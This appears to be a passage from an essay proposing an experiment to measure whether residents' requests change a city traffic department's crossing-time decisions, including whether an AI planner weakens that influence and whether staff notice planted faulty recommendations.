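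**The team can record whether requests change decisions.** Suppose the department lengthens the crossing time at 46 of the 100 crossings where the team helped people who wanted more time, and at 22 of the 100 where it helped the other side. Requests then changed the share of crossings given more time by 24 percentage points, give or take about 13. In the rubber-stamp city, the difference would be around 0, even if most crossing times happened to suit residents.

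The ideal result is below 100 points, because a department that always obeyed whoever filed a form would be easy to capture. The team should therefore survey residents at each crossing beforehand and check whether requests have more effect when a majority supports them.

The team reports the share of all requests that led to a change within 30 days and within 90 days. Requests that never led to a change stay in the total. The team also compares neighbourhoods, because an average of 24 points could combine 40 points in richer areas with 8 in poorer ones.

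To separate the AI planner's effect, staff decide at a random half of the crossings without seeing its recommendation. If requests move decisions by 36 points at these crossings and by 12 points at the others, the planner is probably weakening residents' influence. This comparison needs more than 200 crossings to be precise. It also gives the department a baseline that doesn't depend on old records, although staff who have relied on the planner for years may no longer decide as they did before it arrived.

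To test reversal, the team helps the other side ask for the old timings back at a random half of the crossings that changed. The department also runs a set of junctions without the planner for a week, and the team plants a few faulty recommendations to see who notices. The recall city might show little response to individual requests but pass this part easily, so the team should report each result separately instead of averaging them.

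The team reports a pluralism score beside the results. In the same month, it asks the department's AI system about crossing times, then scores how many of the residents' views the system covers and how closely its stated percentages match the survey. If the system describes opinion almost perfectly while requests change nothing, the city will see both facts together.

The department may behave better if it knows about the test, so the team should get approval from elected officials in advance without telling staff which crossings it chose. Help for one side could also affect neighbouring streets, so the crossings should be far apart. People who can influence crossing times may not be able to influence whether the city buys the planner. For decisions that large, researchers would still need recall exercises, case studies and natural events that change public opinion.

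Testing a single department can't show whether pluralism scores are evidence of influence. If 40 departments ran the same test, researchers could compare how often scores were low in departments where requests changed nothing and in departments where requests changed decisions. These rates would give a first estimate of how worried people should be about a low score.
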